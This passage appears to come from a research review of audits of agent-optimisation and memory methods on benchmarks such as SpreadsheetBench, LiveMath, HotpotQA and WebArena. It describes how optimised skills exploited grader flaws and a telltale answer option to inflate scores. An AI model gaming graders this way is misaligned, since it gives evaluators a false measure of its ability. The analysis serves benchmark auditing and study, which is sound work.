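| AIME 2025 | +39.5 | +57.8 | +2.5 |
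| HotpotQA | +6.7 | +12.6 | +5.5 |

Zeng and colleagues did not test the skills from the original SkillOpt paper. But the table includes all six of that paper's benchmarks, and the paper's spreadsheet skill contains the same advice to write values. So much of the 38.9-point gain that Yang and colleagues report on SpreadsheetBench probably has the same source. This would also explain why a short hand-written skill had already produced most of that gain.

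LiveMath's fault is in its questions. Nie and colleagues noticed an answer option stating that a stronger result can be proved. This option appears in 85 of the 177 questions in the released sets, and Zeng and colleagues found that it was correct in all 85. The whole gain from SkillOpt-Lite's skill came from these questions. Shen and colleagues report that SkillOpt-Lite beat SkillOpt on LiveMath by 25.4 points with GPT-5.4 nano, but that may be mainly because SkillOpt-Lite's skill made the model choose this option more often.

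A one-sentence rule was not enough to exploit LiveMath fully. With that rule, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the option in 27% of the questions where that option was correct, and in 92% with the full skill. The full skill also explained why the other options were usually understated, listed the ways the option might be worded, and repeated the instruction just before the final answer.

### Why an untouched holdout set did not reveal the shortcuts

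The optimisation in these experiments did not use the holdout tasks, but the gains on them were still misleading. As with the defect that Huang and colleagues found, the same grader scored the training, validation and holdout sets, so the shortcut raised the holdout score too.

With GPT-5.6 Luna on SpreadsheetBench, the measured gain was 38.4 points. After the repair, 5.9 points remained; the other 32.5 came from the grader.

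The starting agent's score would have been a better clue. It rose from 35.3% to 69.4% when the researchers repaired the grader, so about half of the attempts that the original grader had marked as wrong were correct. Someone who read a sample of the starting agent's failures would soon have found good workbooks marked as wrong. This check takes little effort, and a team can do it before optimising anything.

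On LiveMath, the grader marked answers correctly, but the training and holdout questions had the same pattern. Testing whether the agent had become better at mathematics would require questions without the telltale option or from another source.

Adapting to a strict format can be a real improvement if the user's own software requires that format. For example, a company whose database accepts only bare numbers benefits from a skill that makes the agent write bare numbers. But this gain isn't evidence that the agent has become better at finding the number.

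Noise helps to explain why optimisers find shortcuts so readily. Under the published grader, writing values added about 30 points to the score, and SkillOpt-Lite found this shortcut in all eight runs with GPT-5.4 nano. Under the repaired grader, it still added about 6 points, because LibreOffice, which the grader used for recalculation, can't evaluate some functions. That is two or three of the 39 validation tasks, about as much as scores vary by chance. Only 2 of 12 new artifacts produced with the repaired grader included this shortcut.

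### Gains that survived

Grader shortcuts did not explain all of GEPA's gains. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompt still gained 5.5 to 7.6 points after the grader was repaired. When the researchers ran GEPA again with the repaired grader, the share of needed articles that the agent found rose by about 10 points, which explains the improvement. On HoVer, which also depends on finding several documents, they found no shortcut, and the gains were 8 to 13 points. With two of the three models, one sentence recovered only about 40% of the gain, so other parts of GEPA's longer prompt also contributed.

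They also found no shortcut on ALFWorld or on PUPA, which tests whether an agent keeps private details from an outside model. A one-sentence instruction to replace the user's details with placeholders reproduced PUPA's gains of 10 to 18 points, but this is the behaviour the benchmark is meant to reward. The one-sentence test therefore shows that a gain is simple, but the gain may still be real. The PUPA result also means that Zeng and colleagues' claim that large gains come from shortcuts is too general, although it holds for most of the largest gains.

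Two harness methods, Meta-Harness and AHE, gained 16 to 32 points on ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The starting agent remembered only its last two steps, and one run gained 29 points by changing only this setting. The improvement is real, but it comes from repairing a weak starting agent, so it is little evidence of what the methods could add to a good one.

After the repairs, the starting agents scored 88% to 94% on DocVQA, so no skill could have gained much there. The researchers wrote each rule after reading the artifacts, so their results show that one sentence is enough for most of the gain, but not that the rest of an artifact is useless. The developers of the audited methods do not appear to have published a reply.

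### When the order of tasks changes the result

Three months earlier, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn while they work, in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. After each task, the agent writes notes in a memory and uses them on later tasks. There is no separate training set, but each score still measures performance on an unseen task, because the agent attempts the task before writing notes about it.

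The researchers tested two memory methods, ReasoningBank and the older Agent Workflow Memory, on three web-browsing benchmarks with GPT-5-mini. They completed three full runs of each setting. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with memory than without it. On the 180 WebArena tasks that use GitLab, a site for sharing code, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

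Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and both methods were compared with the same runs without memory, so the count of 17 is only suggestive. The design also can't separate σ from τ, because each run produced its own memory and one score. The experiments by Zeng and colleagues could separate them, and ReasoningBank's τ on Terminal-Bench was at most 1.3 points. Those experiments froze the memory before testing, so an early mistake couldn't spread during the test.

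WebArena's usual task order starts with easy tasks. Without memory, the agent solved about 75% of the early tasks and less than 40% of those after roughly the 150th. In this order, ReasoningBank raised the average score by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. In two random orders, it lowered the score by an average of 4.5 points. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, ReasoningBank scored slightly higher than the agent without memory in every order.

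Ye and colleagues read some of the memories to find out how runs diverge. In one example, a map website failed to load, so the agent estimated a distance with a formula for the shortest line across a sphere. The estimate was occasionally accepted as correct, and the agent stored the method and used it on later tasks, even though the benchmark expected the website's route planner. The agent used the formula more often when it entered the memory earlier.

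Other notes recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not use, because it had only a browser. Ye and colleagues therefore also gave the note-writing model the grading criteria for the finished task, error messages from the website, and a list of actions the agent could not take. In one random order, this raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, but the agent without memory scored 54.8%.
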